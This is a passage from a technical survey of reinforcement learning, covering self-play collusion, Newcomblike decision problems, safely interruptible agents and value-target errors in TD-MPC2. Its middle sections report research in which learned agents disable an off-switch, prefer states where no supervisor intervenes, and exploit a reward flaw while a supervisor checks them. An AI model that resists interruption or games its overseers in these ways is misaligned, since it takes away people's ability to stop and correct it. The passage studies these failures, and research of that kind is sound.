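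Xu and Zhao (2024), in *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion*, dispute that such cooperation is permanent. They proved that Q-learners without memory reach the competitive outcome in the long run if they explore rarely but never stop exploring. The proof covers a class of games that includes the prisoner's dilemma. The smooth equations keep the two learners exactly alike, but in step-by-step learning, small differences between them build up until they fall into mutual defection, which is hard to escape. Reaching mutual defection can take extremely long when the discount is close to 1. In their simulations, lowering the discount from 0.99 to 0.01 substantially reduced cooperation for values of *g* up to 1.6.

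When an agent plays against its own past, the failures at a discount of zero may be less fragile than that last result suggests. Such an agent has only one set of estimates, which can't diverge as the estimates of two separate learners can. Its running averages also become harder to change as data accumulates. The 50,000-step runs are therefore probably still the best evidence on how long this particular failure lasts.

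Both groups of economists found that updating the estimates for all actions at the same rate removes the problem. Xu and Zhao consider a learner that calculates after every step what each action would have earned against the opponent's actual move. In the game against one's own past, this learner would evaluate both actions against the same previous action every time, so defecting would stay ahead by exactly 0.5. A learner that could see its previous action and kept separate averages for the two cases would also pass.

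### Selection between learners, and swapping their environments

The other method that failed was population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel. After every interval of *T* steps, it replaces the lowest-scoring fifth with copies of the highest-scoring fifth and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. Each learner used REINFORCE with a discount of zero, which had passed on its own. A learner's score was only its reward on the last step of the interval. In large populations with short intervals, the learners often came to cooperate.

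One reason is that the selection covers more time than a single learner does. To isolate the effect of this longer span, Krueger and colleagues replaced the population with an outer learner that maximised the total reward over the last *T* steps. This outer learner produced cooperation only when *T* was above 1.

Population-based training produced cooperation even at *T* = 1, where the longer view can't explain it. The paper attributes this to the same correlation that misled the Q-learner. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated one step ago too, so it tends to score better. In the paper's example, one member of a cooperating population starts to defect. The defector earns 0.5 and the training copies it, but on the next step it earns −0.5, less than the cooperators' 0.

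The proposed remedy, context swapping, runs one copy of the environment per learner and moves every learner to the next copy after each step. The benefit of cooperating then goes to the next learner to arrive. Cooperation fell to nearly the normal level in most settings, though it still reached 20% with ten learners and an interval of one step. No Q-learning run with context swapping ended in mostly cooperative play.

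It did not help in a simulated news recommender. As in Farquhar and colleagues' recommender test, the simulation had ten types of reader and ten types of article, and readers grew more interested in whatever the system showed them. Here they also used the service more if they liked the top article. A small neural network learned to predict their clicks. Population-based training made the network's accuracy rise faster, but it also made readers' interests drift sooner and further. Only learners with more than 60% accuracy caused this extra drift. Less accurate learners caused less drift with population-based training than without it.

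Adding context swapping left the drift about the same. Without population-based training, swapping mainly slowed the learning. The copies start with identical readers, but the readers come to differ, so after each swap the learner's predictions are wrong for its new readers. Krueger and colleagues consider the method unsuitable for this environment. A real news service also doesn't have twenty separate populations of readers to rotate through.

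### When the environment responds to the policy

In the dilemma above, the agent's influence passes through an action it took. Other people may also respond to what they expect the agent to do, before it acts. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a self-driving car that chooses at random each day between careful and aggressive driving. It would find that careful days bring fewer accidents and slightly longer journeys. But if a whole fleet is known to drive carefully every day, other drivers start to cut in front of its cars. Journeys then take even longer, and some of the gain in safety is lost.

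They model such cases as Newcomblike decision processes. In an ordinary decision process, the reward and the next state depend on the current state and action. In a Newcomblike one they can also depend directly on the policy π. The name comes from a puzzle about a predictor who has put money in a closed box only if it expects the agent to take that box alone and leave a second, smaller sum. In Bell and colleagues' version, the predictor expects each choice with the probability the policy gives it. If the agent takes one box with probability *p*, the two choices are worth

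$$q_\pi(\text{one box}) = 10p \qquad q_\pi(\text{both boxes}) = 5 + 10p$$

Taking both boxes is worth 5 more under every policy. But a policy's average reward is 5 + 5*p*, so the best policy is to take one box every time, for a reward of 10. Dividing the values of taking one box and taking both by ten, then subtracting 1, gives exactly the values of cooperating and defecting, respectively, in Krueger and colleagues' game under an unchanging policy.

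The central result concerns ratifiable policies, a term from philosophical decision theory. A policy is strongly ratifiable if every action it sometimes takes has the highest value available, with all values calculated on the assumption that the agent follows that same policy:

$$\pi(a|s) > 0 \;\Rightarrow\; q_\pi(s,a) = \max_{b} q_\pi(s,b)$$

The theorem applies to learners that choose actions by their estimated values. Suppose such a learner eventually takes only the actions it rates highest, and its estimates become accurate if its policy settles down. Then any policy it settles on is strongly ratifiable in the states it keeps visiting. This is because if some other action were better under the final policy, the learner would eventually rate that action higher and change its policy.

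Always taking one box fails this test, because at *p* = 1 taking both boxes would be worth 15 instead of 10. Always taking both boxes passes, because at *p* = 0 taking both is worth 5 and taking one is worth 0. It is the only ratifiable policy, so a learner that converges in this game earns 5, half of the 10 it could get by always taking one box.

An earlier experiment had the opposite result. In *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles*, Meyer, Feldmaier and Shen (2016) found that standard learners reach the solution with the highest expected utility, which is to take one box when the predictor is accurate. Their predictor's accuracy was fixed however the agent behaved, so each choice had a fixed average reward and the puzzle became an ordinary learning problem.

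A learner may never settle on a policy. In another of Bell and colleagues' examples, Death has predicted whether the agent will be in Damascus or Aleppo and waits there. If the prediction follows the agent's policy, the only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time. A learner that takes its highest-rated action except for occasional exploration can't do this, so it never converges. In a version where being caught in Aleppo is less bad, a learner that randomises more smoothly found the right mixture, provided it reduced its randomness slowly enough.

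The cooperating Q-learner doesn't contradict the theorem, because its exploration rate stays at 10% and its preferred action keeps changing. Bell and colleagues also derived conditions on how often a learner can take each action in the long run when its policy never settles. For the two boxes, these conditions seem to allow a learner that takes one box almost all the time but repeatedly switches to taking both for short periods.

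A learner that always takes both boxes chooses as if it couldn't affect the predictor, as influence-blind choice requires, but this depends on the particular rewards. The values of both actions contain the term 10*p*, so the policy's effect on the predictor cancels out when they are compared. In a coordination game from the same paper, the agent meets an opponent who follows the same policy. Each gets 2 if both choose *a*, 1 if both choose *b*, and nothing otherwise. If the policy chooses *a* with probability *p*, the actions *a* and *b* are worth 2*p* and 1 − *p*. Always choosing *a*, always choosing *b*, and choosing *a* a third of the time are all ratifiable. A learner with accurate values that has so far chosen *a* less than a third of the time will rate *b* higher, so it may settle on *b*, which earns half as much as always choosing *a*.

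The same difference between a stable policy and the best one appears in performative reinforcement learning, more recent work in which deploying a policy changes the environment's rewards and transitions. The usual method repeatedly retrains the agent in the environment its last policy produced, until the policy stops changing. According to *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025), all the earlier work it surveys aimed for this stable policy, which is generally not the best one. The paper looks for an algorithm that reaches the best policy. *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies the setting mostly without assuming that a small policy change has only a small effect on the environment.

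### An agent that evaluates whole policies

A learner can avoid the ratifiability trap by assigning values to policies instead of actions. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues built a small agent that does this (*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, 2026). Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of decision-making for agents whose models can't include the whole truth about the world. When the agent has no basis for assigning probabilities to several possibilities, it judges each policy by the possibility in which that policy does worst.

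In their two-box test, the open box holds 1 and the closed one holds 10 or nothing. The agent calculates how the predictor would respond to each policy in a list, then picks the best policy. It takes only the closed box when the predictor's accuracy is above 0.55 and both boxes when it is below, which is optimal. But the researchers gave it the rewards and the accuracy in advance, so it had nothing to learn. Its pessimism doesn't seem to contribute either, because the worst case and the expected case are the same in a fully known environment. The good result comes from comparing policies using a correct model of how the predictor reacts to them, which an influence-blind agent lacks.

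The infra-Bayesian agent did learn in a separate test without a predictor. One of two levers gave a reward more often, but in risky worlds it also occasionally lost the agent 1,000. When 99% of worlds were risky, the agent's median regret (its shortfall against a player who knew everything) was 9.6. An ordinary Bayesian agent that started with the correct 99% had the same median, and one that started by giving risky worlds a 1% chance had a median of about 610. When 99% of worlds were safe, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution raised its median regret to 39.6, compared with 0.4 for a Bayesian agent with the correct starting probability. Aryal and colleagues note that their method works only for small problems in which the state doesn't change, and that extending it to neural networks remains an open problem.

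### How much of this applies to deep search

Limiting a choice rule to the present step doesn't make the choice influence-blind, and this is the result from these small experiments that carries over most directly. Whether the Q-learner's failure would occur in a search system depends partly on what the system can observe. Search compares actions from the same state. If that state includes the previous action, a one-step search with an accurate reward model always scores defecting 0.5 higher than cooperating. If the previous action is missing, a model fitted to the Q-learner's records would predict about −0.07 for both actions, and the search would tie them too. In Go and chess, the board shows nearly everything that earlier moves have changed, whereas a customer's trust in a telephone seller is much harder to observe.

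Another difference is that the Q-learner's averages weight old and new data equally, whereas AlphaZero trains mostly on fairly recent games. Favoring recent data offers less protection than it might seem to. Banchio and Mantegazza's learners also discounted old data, but they still cooperated because their estimates for the action they weren't taking went so long without an update. Giving a move a policy prior near zero has a similar effect in tree search, since the agent then hardly ever gathers new data about it.

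*Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) proves that certain Q-learners learn to cooperate with copies of themselves, and finds the same behaviour in deep Q-learning, which uses a neural network instead of a table. A learner's size alone therefore does not prevent this cooperation. However, these learners can remember earlier moves, so they may cooperate because defection brings retaliation.

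The ratifiability theorem covers neural networks as long as their estimates converge to the true values, but Bell and colleagues leave model-based learners and policy-gradient methods for future work. AlphaZero and MuZero also choose actions by visit counts, which depend on the prior as well as the values, so the theorem doesn't apply to them as it stands. The prisoner's dilemma would be an easy test for a MuZero-style agent with a discount of zero. Running it once with the previous action visible and once with that action hidden would show whether the learned model brings the tie back.

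## Actions that are overridden: which value targets record it

An agent doesn't always carry out the action it chooses. Exploration may replace it with a random action, or a supervisor may override it. Whether the learned values reflect these changes depends largely on where the training target gets the agent's next action.

The textbook example is the cliff walk. An agent crosses a grid from one corner to another, with a cliff along the direct route. Each step earns a reward of −1, and stepping off the cliff earns −100 and puts the agent back at the start. One step in ten is random. In the usual layout, ten cells border the cliff, and in each the agent has a 2.5% chance of randomly stepping off. If it keeps to the edge, it falls on roughly one crossing in five.

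Q-learning's target ignores what the agent actually does next, so the agent still learns to walk along the cliff edge. Sarsa's target includes the random steps, so the cells by the cliff get low values and the agent learns a longer path further away. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* explains that Sarsa converges to the values of the exploring policy, and to the optimal values only if the exploration dies out. Only Sarsa's values therefore include the agent's influence on itself through its later random steps.

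### Interruptions as changes of action

Orseau and Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016) asks the same question about a human who sometimes stops the agent. In their example, a warehouse robot can sort boxes inside for a reward of 0.6 or go outside and carry in a box for a reward of 1. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it back in. The average reward for going outside is therefore 0.5, so a robot that learns from these averages will stay inside, although its designers wanted it to fetch boxes.

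They want the robot to learn as if nobody would ever interrupt it again. To get there, they stop treating the interruption as an event in the world and treat it as a temporary change in the agent's own policy. In state *s* the agent then acts according to

$$\dot\pi(a|s) = \theta I(s)\,\pi_{\text{INT}}(a|s) + \big(1-\theta I(s)\big)\,\pi(a|s)$$

Here π is what the agent would do if it were not interrupted, π_INT is what the interruption makes it do, and θ*I*(*s*) is the chance of an interruption. An agent is safely interruptible if, despite the interruptions, π approaches the policy that would be best without them.

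This can fail in a world with two states. In the first state, the agent can earn 0.9 and stay, or earn 1 and move to the second. In the second, it can earn 1 at every step, but a supervisor sometimes forces it back to the first state with no reward for that step. With a discount of 0.5, moving is worth 2 without interruptions and staying is worth 1.8. If the supervisor intervenes half the time, moving is worth only 1.6. An agent that learns the value of its interrupted behaviour will therefore stay in the first state, where the supervisor never intervenes.

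Orseau and Armstrong proved that Sarsa can end up this way and that Q-learning is safely interruptible. Their small modification, Safe Sarsa, fixes the problem by drawing the next action in its target from π, even when an interruption made the agent do something else. The proofs require the agent to keep trying every action in every state, so if the chance of an interruption approaches certainty, it must do so slowly. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether methods that search directly for a good policy could be made safe too.

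*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic et al., 2017) tested neural-network agents on two such problems. In one, a cell on the way to the goal has a 50% chance of stopping the agent for the rest of the episode, and a button on a longer path disables that cell. A2C, a method that adjusts its policy directly, learned to use the button, while Rainbow, a descendant of Q-learning, did not.

In the other problem, a flask of whisky gives the agent a reward of 5 but makes 90% of its later actions random, so it struggles to reach a gold coin worth 50. Rainbow drank the whisky. When the researchers gave it Sarsa's update rule, it walked around the flask. The researchers wanted the agent to ignore changes to its actions in the off-switch problem, but here ignoring them reduced its reward.

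Rainbow ignored the off-switch only when the researchers changed its code so that it learned from the action that was executed rather than the one it had proposed. They also restricted Rainbow to targets with a single recorded reward, because with three it quickly learned to avoid the whisky.

### Four objectives

Leike and colleagues put the difference down to on-policy and off-policy learning. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, showed that this isn't the right division. They defined a modified-action Markov decision process, which is an ordinary decision process with one extra part:

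$$P_A(a \mid \pi, s)$$

The probability that action *a* is executed in state *s* when the agent's policy is π equals π(*a*|*s*) in an ordinary process. It can also reflect a supervisor, a damaged motor or random exploration, and it may depend on the whole policy, including what the agent would do in other states. The policy π is called the virtual policy, and the resulting behaviour the empirical policy.

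In an ordinary process, several standard objectives lead to the same best policy. Once actions can change, they come apart. Reward maximisation looks for the policy with the highest actual return:

$$\pi^{\text{RM}} = \arg\max_\pi \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R_t \;\Big|\; \pi\Big]$$

The other three objectives learn action values and pick the action with the highest one. They differ in the next action *a′*. Bellman optimality, which Q-learning aims for, takes the best:

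$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\max_{a'} Q(s',a')\big]$$

The virtual policy value takes the action the policy would choose, as Safe Sarsa does:

$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\,\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi(s')}\big[Q(s',a')\big]$$

The empirical policy value takes the action that is executed, as ordinary Sarsa does:

$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\,\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim P_A(\cdot|\pi,s')}\big[Q(s',a')\big]$$

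$P_A$ doesn't appear in the formulas for Bellman optimality and the virtual policy value, so their solutions are the optimal policy and values of the same world without modifications, even though the agent trained in a world with them. Langlois and Everitt count the result for Bellman optimality among their most significant.

The empirical policy value accounts for changes to every later action, but it scores the present action *a* as if *a* were certain to be executed. An agent that follows it has a reason to prefer states where its later actions are executed, but no reason to change its present choice to avoid an override. Reward maximisation gives the agent a reason to do both.

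| Objective | Learner | Overrides that affect its choice |
|---|---|---|
| Reward maximisation | evolution strategies | present and later |
| Bellman optimality | Q-learning | none |
| Virtual policy value | Virtual Sarsa | none |
| Empirical policy value | Empirical Sarsa | later only |

Langlois and Everitt proved that the three learners that use a table of values converge to these solutions if every action is executed in every state infinitely often. A supervisor who always blocks some action would break that condition, however much the agent explores. The result for empirical Sarsa also requires that a solution exist, and there may be none. In their counterexample, an action looks best unless the agent is certain to take it, in which case an override makes it a bad choice. So no policy is best according to its own values, much as no deterministic policy was stable for the agent trying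 to avoid Death in Damascus or Aleppo.

### Why the on-policy label doesn't settle it

On-policy methods learn about the policy the agent follows, but when something overrides the agent's actions, that policy could be either the virtual one or the empirical one. Virtual Sarsa is on-policy and learns the same values as Q-learning. Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies are also on-policy, but they adapt to different things.

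The off-policy label is an equally poor guide to whether an algorithm's values record overridden actions. Rainbow's update takes a maximum over next actions, as Q-learning's does, but its target also includes three recorded rewards, and it learned to avoid the whisky. The second and third rewards depend on the actions the agent executed while drunk, so the target includes the effects of drinking before the maximum is applied.

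(Leaving out overrides also doesn't guarantee correct values. The Q-learner in the prisoner's dilemma against its own last move went wrong without any override, because it couldn't see part of the state.)

### What the trained agents did

Langlois and Everitt built a small test in which a supervisor reacts to the policy as a whole. The agent chooses whether to do a task in simulation or in reality, and 10% of the time it gets the other one. The reward for completing the task is 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, and exploiting a flaw in the reward adds 1 in either case. If the agent ends up in reality, the supervisor first runs the agent's policy in simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent gets a reward of −3.

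Each learner was trained 100 times for ten million steps, and its 100 runs all gave the same policy. The rewards in the last column follow from the rules of the test.

| Learner | Chooses | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | reality | exploits | tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Virtual Sarsa | reality | exploits | tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | simulation | exploits | tries to exploit | 0.6 |
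| Evolution strategies | reality | completes | exploits | 2.7 |

An agent that chose reality and completed the task everywhere would average 1.8. Q-learning estimates the value of choosing reality as 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8, because its values leave out the supervisor, and millions of steps at −2.6 don't correct the estimate. Empirical Sarsa avoids reality because it has learned that reality tends to end in an abort. It still exploits the flaw wherever it is, because the values of its actions there differ only in immediate reward.

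Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa are preferable here, despite earning the least reward, because the supervisor sees the flaw in the reward at once. Hubinger similarly defended LCDT as a rule that lets bad behaviour show up in training.

They also reran the off-switch and whisky problems with small tables instead of neural networks. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa left the off-switch alone and drank the whisky, while Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies disabled the off-switch and avoided the whisky. The appendix reports the same final behaviour in all ten runs of each learner, though the plots show 15 runs. But in the off-switch problem, individual Virtual Sarsa runs switched back and forth during training, probably because the learning rate was fixed.

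No learner behaved as desired in both problems, and none of the four objectives could make one do so, because each treats the two kinds of change alike. A designer can treat them differently by choosing which action the training data record. If the data record the action the agent chose, a random drunken step counts as a possible outcome of that choice, and Q-learning will learn to avoid the whisky. If the data record the executed action, Q-learning's values don't reflect the randomness. The code change that Rainbow needed had the same purpose. Choosing what to record works only when the override depends only on the agent's choice in the current state, which rules out a supervisor who inspects the whole policy.

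A further experiment isolates the present action by limiting each episode to one step, so Empirical Sarsa has no later actions to take into account. Three levers give rewards of 1, 0 and −1, and the test tends to execute whichever levers the policy makes unlikely. Like Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa, Empirical Sarsa always chose the best lever and averaged −0.46. Evolution strategies put most of their probability on the worst lever and averaged 0.55. REINFORCE, the policy-gradient method that passed the prisoner's dilemma test, split its choices between the two better levers and averaged −0.54, which fits none of the four objectives. Langlois and Everitt left that case for later work, so the 2016 question about policy search is only partly answered.

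### Where search targets fall

None of these researchers tested a tree search. What follows is an inference from how search systems build their value targets.

AlphaZero's value target, the result of the game, is empirical. If somebody replaced some of AlphaZero's moves during training, the results would reflect the replacements, just as Leela Chess Zero's results reflected induced blunders.

A target that combines several recorded rewards with a later estimate is harder to classify, because the estimate may or may not be empirical. The AlphaZero variant in *Improving Robustness of AlphaZero Algorithms to Test-Time Environment Changes* (2025) adds up *n* recorded rewards and then adds the network's raw value. This target is entirely empirical, because the network learned that value from earlier targets of the same form, so overrides beyond the *n*th step still affect the target, as the slips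 do in Sarsa.

MuZero's value target for Atari ends with the search's value. This part of the target is closer to a virtual policy value, because nobody overrides the actions the search chooses in its tree. It is not purely virtual, since the tree stops at leaves whose values were learned from recorded rewards. Overrides can also affect the search through the model. If the records list chosen actions instead of executed ones, the model learns the overrides as part of the world, and the search will predict them.

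Other systems lean further one way or the other. *A0C* (2018), a version of AlphaZero for continuous actions, drops the game result and trains on an off-policy estimate from the action values at the root of the search. It doesn't weight these by visit counts, because many visits in a small tree are exploratory. *Belief Embedding Tree Search* (2026) has a setting λ that blends the two kinds:

$$z_t = r_t + \gamma\big[(1-\lambda)\,\bar v_{t+1} + \lambda\, z_{t+1}\big]$$

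Here $\bar v$ is the search's value at the root and *r* is a recorded reward. At λ = 0 the target uses one recorded reward and then the search's value. At λ = 1 it uses recorded rewards to the end of the stretch of play.

Developers usually choose among these targets for speed and accuracy. *Combining Off and On-Policy Training in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) found that a value target taken from MuZero's search, used alone, sped up early learning and raised final rewards in MiniGrid's grid worlds. This target did less well in Cart Pole, where recorded rewards arrive throughout the episode and already provide a good signal.

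Boige, Boumaza and Scherrer (2026), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play*, compared targets in games where a solver can compute the correct values. Their method uses no tree search in training. Its target is the value of the move the network rates best, looking one step ahead (Bellman optimality for two players). In Connect Four and in Hex on a 7×7 board, it learned more accurate values than their AlphaZero did with up to 512 simulations per move, although 30% of the moves in its training games were random. If the targets had been the final results of those games, they would have reflected the random moves. The comparison doesn't show how much of AlphaZero's larger error came from its own imperfect later moves, because a single result per game is also a noisy target.

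### A planner at the warehouse door

The warehouse robot shows how the value target affects a fixed planner. Suppose the robot can either sort boxes for a reward of 0.6 or walk to the door, step outside for no reward, and then carry in a box for a reward of 1. Half the time it rains, and a person replaces the carrying action with a shutdown that pays 0. The episode ends there, and the discount is 1. The planner looks one step ahead, so it compares 0.6 with the leaf value at the door. The records list executed actions, so the model correctly predicts that carrying a box pays 1.

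| Value target at the door | Leaf value | Planner's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Final result | 0.5 | sort boxes |
| One recorded reward, then the network's raw value | 0.5 | sort boxes |
| One recorded reward, then the search's value | 1 | go outside |
| Two recorded rewards | 0.5 | sort boxes |
| Blend with setting λ | 1 − λ/2 | go outside if λ is below 0.8 |

The search code is the same in every row and does not mention the person, yet with the empirical targets the planner still ends up preferring the place where nobody overrides it. The person's decision lies beyond the leaf, so an LCDT-style planner would have no link to cut. In a system like MuZero with *n* = 10, an override within the next ten steps would enter the target through the recorded rewards. A later override would enter only to the extent that the search's leaf values include it.

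Once the robot stays inside, it also stops collecting data about the door. Its estimate would remain at 0.5 even if the rain stopped for good, unless exploration took it outside again.

Changing the records can have the same effect as changing the target. *Enter the Matrix* (2017) proposes moving an interrupted agent into a simulation, where it continues to collect rewards as if it had not been interrupted. Every target in the table, including the final result, would then give a leaf value of about 1. If the records instead listed the actions the agent chose, the model would learn that carrying a box yields an average reward of 0.5, and every target would give 0.5.

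A leaf value of 1 leaves out the person's interventions but, like the optimal values in the corridor, is still not influence-blind. It also overestimates the return from trips outside, which is actually 0.5. The overestimate is harmless if the designers want the robot to behave as though nobody will stop it. But if the robot loses half its boxes to a faulty gripper, they would want a leaf value of 0.5. If the log records both the chosen and the executed action, the designers can choose between these values separately for each kind of override.

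## TD-MPC2: values for one policy, data from another

TD-MPC2 is a system that controls simulated robots. At every step, a neural network proposes actions and a planner replaces them with better ones, but the value network estimates what would happen if the robot followed the original proposals. AlphaZero's values instead describe the agent as it acts with search.

### How TD-MPC2 plans and learns

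Hansen, Su and Wang (2023) tested TD-MPC2 on 104 tasks, such as walking, running and moving objects, using the same settings for all of them. An action in these tasks is a list of up to 39 numbers that drive the robot's joints. A planner can't list every possible action, as it could with chess moves, so it samples some.

The method is a form of model predictive control (MPC), in which a controller plans a short way ahead, takes the first action and then plans again. With the default settings, the planner draws 512 sequences of three actions, 24 of them from the policy prior (here called the network policy, because it does more than steer the search). A learned model predicts where each sequence leads, and the planner gives it the score

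$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \gamma^3\, Q\big(s_3, p(s_3)\big)$$

The first three terms are predicted rewards. The last is the leaf value, a learned action value *Q* for the action that the network policy *p* would choose where the look-ahead stops. The planner keeps the 64 best sequences, draws new ones near them, and repeats this six to eight times before it acts.

Everything the planner does goes into a store of past experience, from which the system trains its model, its values and its network policy. The target for the value of a recorded action is

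$$r_t + \gamma\, Q\big(s_{t+1}, p(s_{t+1})\big)$$

The reward comes from the planner's action, but the network policy chooses the next action in the target, regardless of what the planner did next. In Langlois and Everitt's terms, this is a virtual policy value, where the planner plays the supervisor who overrides. Using the network saves much computation, since the system would otherwise have to run the planner for every target. Training also pushes the network policy towards actions with a high *Q*.

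In the corridor from the first section, suppose that the network policy sometimes turns back in the right-hand cell, while the planner always steps straight out. AlphaZero's value for that cell would rise to 1. An accurate TD-MPC2 value would stay at 0.84, the cell's value under the network policy. But that figure depends on the value of turning back there. Because the planner never does so, the value network has to estimate it without examples.

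### Errors of 15% to 2,159%

In *TD-M(PC)²*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how accurate these value estimates are. They let the network policy act alone for 100 episodes and compared its average discounted return with the value estimate at the start of an episode. The estimate was too high in all four tasks. It was 15% too high in Hopper-Stand, where each action has four numbers, and 231% too high in Dog-Trot, where each has 36. In two tasks using a humanoid robot with hands, where each action has 61 numbers, it was 746% too high for walking over slopes and 2,159% too high for running.

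An error of 2,159% means the estimate is about 23 times the real return. The error is this large partly because the network policy can barely run, so the real return it is divided by is small. In *Dream-MPC* (Spieler and Behnke, 2026), TD-MPC2 trained on the same running task scored 8 with the network policy alone and 136 with the planner.

These errors do less harm than their size suggests. The planner only compares sequences, so an error that raises every leaf value by the same amount does not change its choice. Lin and colleagues also compare worst-case bounds. With a three-step look-ahead and a discount of 0.99, the planner's bound is about a third as sensitive to value errors as the bound for a policy that follows the values. Still, TD-MPC2 did poorly on many of the humanoid tasks, and Lin and colleagues attribute this to the values.

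### Why the agent's own data don't correct the values

A learner that acts on its own values tends to correct those that are too high, because they lead it to states where it receives less reward than they predicted. Lin and colleagues show how a planner can miss this correction, using a graph with six states, two of them terminal, where the best outcome is worth 10. The planner knows the rewards and looks one step ahead.

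Suppose the other terminal state gives a reward of 2 but has a learned value of 12 (both numbers are made up). When the agent starts on the left, both terminal states are one move away, so the look-ahead reaches them. The planner compares the real rewards of 10 and 2 and always chooses the 10. The agent therefore never visits the overrated state, and that state's learned value stays at 12. When the agent starts on the right, each terminal state is two moves away, behind a middle state. The look-ahead stops short of them, so the planner relies on the learned values and heads for the overrated state. A policy with no look-ahead would have gone to the overrated state on its first attempt from the left, received 2, and corrected the estimate.

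In the graph, the error lasts only until an episode starts on the right, so Lin and colleagues describe a delay in correcting the values. They argue that the delay is much worse in TD-MPC2 because the errors carry over from one round of training to the next. The network policy moves towards actions that the values overrate, and the values then learn from targets that use those actions. The planner seldom tries these actions because its search finds many of them to be overrated.

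Lin and colleagues support this with a theorem about the performance gap, the largest difference at any state between the planner's return and the network policy's. The theorem caps the gap after one round of training at a weighted sum of the model's error, the planner's failure to find the best sequence, and the previous round's gap and value error. They conclude that one can always expect a fairly large gap.

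That doesn't follow, because an upper limit only restricts how large the gap can get. They acknowledge that the limit is quite loose, since it uses the worst error at any state. With a discount of 0.99 and three steps of look-ahead, the limit multiplies the previous gap by about 66 and the previous value error by about 13,200. No gap can exceed 100 times the largest reward, so the theorem rules out almost nothing after a round or two.

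Their measurements are better evidence that the errors build up. On the humanoid running task, the value error of TD-MPC2 with one step of look-ahead grew almost linearly for two million steps. With three steps of look-ahead, the error grew faster at first and then slowed.

### Bringing the two policies together

Lin and colleagues' remedy is to keep the network policy close to the behaviour policy, which here is the planner. They store the planner's distribution over actions, μ, with every recorded step, and train the network policy π to maximise

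$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[\,Q(s,a) - \alpha \log \pi(a|s) + \beta \log \mu(a|s)\,\big]$$

The first two terms, which favour high values and some randomness, were already in TD-MPC2. The third favours actions that the planner was likely to take. Adding it takes fewer than ten lines of code and no extra computation.

It reduced the overestimation in all four tasks. Across 13 humanoid tasks, excluding a fourteenth with a different reward scale, the average score after two million steps was more than double TD-MPC2's. On seven tasks from an older benchmark, the DeepMind Control Suite, the average gain was slight and came mainly from the simulated dog. Lin and colleagues also tried a penalty with a twentieth of the weight, and a network policy that only imitates the planner and ignores *Q*. All three versions did about equally well on the two tasks in this comparison. Staying near the planner's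 data therefore seems to matter more than how the network policy improves on it.

In *Bootstrapped Model Predictive Control*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained the network policy only by having it imitate the planner's distribution over actions, and then let the planner start from the improved network. Old plans go out of date, so the system replans for a few stored states on every tenth update, less than 1% of the training samples. On the seven hardest Control Suite tasks, it needed 90,000 steps on average to reach 90% of the final score, compared with 360,000 for TD-MPC2.

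To test where the benefit comes from, they also trained two variants in which the imitating network only suggested sequences to the planner, while the values still described the old network policy. Neither variant did better than TD-MPC2. Performance improved once the imitating network replaced the old one in the value target. In this system, the network policy mattered mostly through the leaf values and much less through the sequences it suggested at the start of the search.

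Spieler and Behnke's scores show how far imitation closes the gap. Each is an average over three training runs.

| Task | TD-MPC2, planner | TD-MPC2, network alone | Bootstrapped MPC, planner | Bootstrapped MPC, network alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog Run | 358 | 89 | 678 | 670 |
| Humanoid Walk | 899 | 142 | 917 | 930 |
| Humanoid with hands, slopes | 237 | 14 | 442 | 250 |
| Humanoid with hands, stairs | 100 | 24 | 403 | 208 |

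The gap is almost gone on the two Control Suite tasks, as Wang and colleagues reported. On the harder humanoid tasks, the network alone still gets only a little over half the planner's score.

Each remedy has a weakness that the other avoids. *EfficientTDMPC* (2026) points out that a penalty based on recorded actions ties the network policy to old plans, which probably slows later learning. Replanning keeps the targets fresh but can bring back actions that the model and the values were not trained on. The paper's method replans with a penalty on uncertain estimates. *Beyond Policy Alignment* (2026) starts from Lin and colleagues' penalty and also changes the value target and the planner's leaf value.

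### Too high for one policy, too low for another

Spieler and Behnke also checked TD-MPC2's values, on Dog Run, and found smaller errors than Lin and colleagues had. The pattern also differed, with values too high early in training and too low at the end. They then let the much stronger network policy from bootstrapped MPC control the dog and used TD-MPC2's value network to predict the returns, and the predictions were too low. The value network of a TD-MPC2 agent trained without its planner did even worse, predicting nearly the same return for every episode, apparently because its training data included no good runs.

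An equation from Ye and Elsheikh (2026), in *DPMPC*, shows how a value can be too high and too low at once. With $\hat V$ for the learned value, it splits the error relative to the planner's return into two parts:

$$\hat V - V_{\text{planner}} = \big(\hat V - V_{\text{network}}\big) + \big(V_{\text{network}} - V_{\text{planner}}\big)$$

Lin and colleagues measured the first part, the learned value's error for the policy it is supposed to describe. The second part is negative whenever the planner is better than the network policy. In the corridor, a learned value of 0.9 for the right-hand cell would be 0.06 too high for the dithering network policy and 0.1 too low for the planner.

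Something similar may hold for the humanoid on slopes. An error of 746% puts the estimate at about 8.5 times the network policy's return, while in Spieler and Behnke's runs the planner scored 17 times as much as the network policy. The same estimate would then be about half of what the planner achieves. (This is only a rough comparison, because the two figures come from different training runs and the scores are not discounted.)

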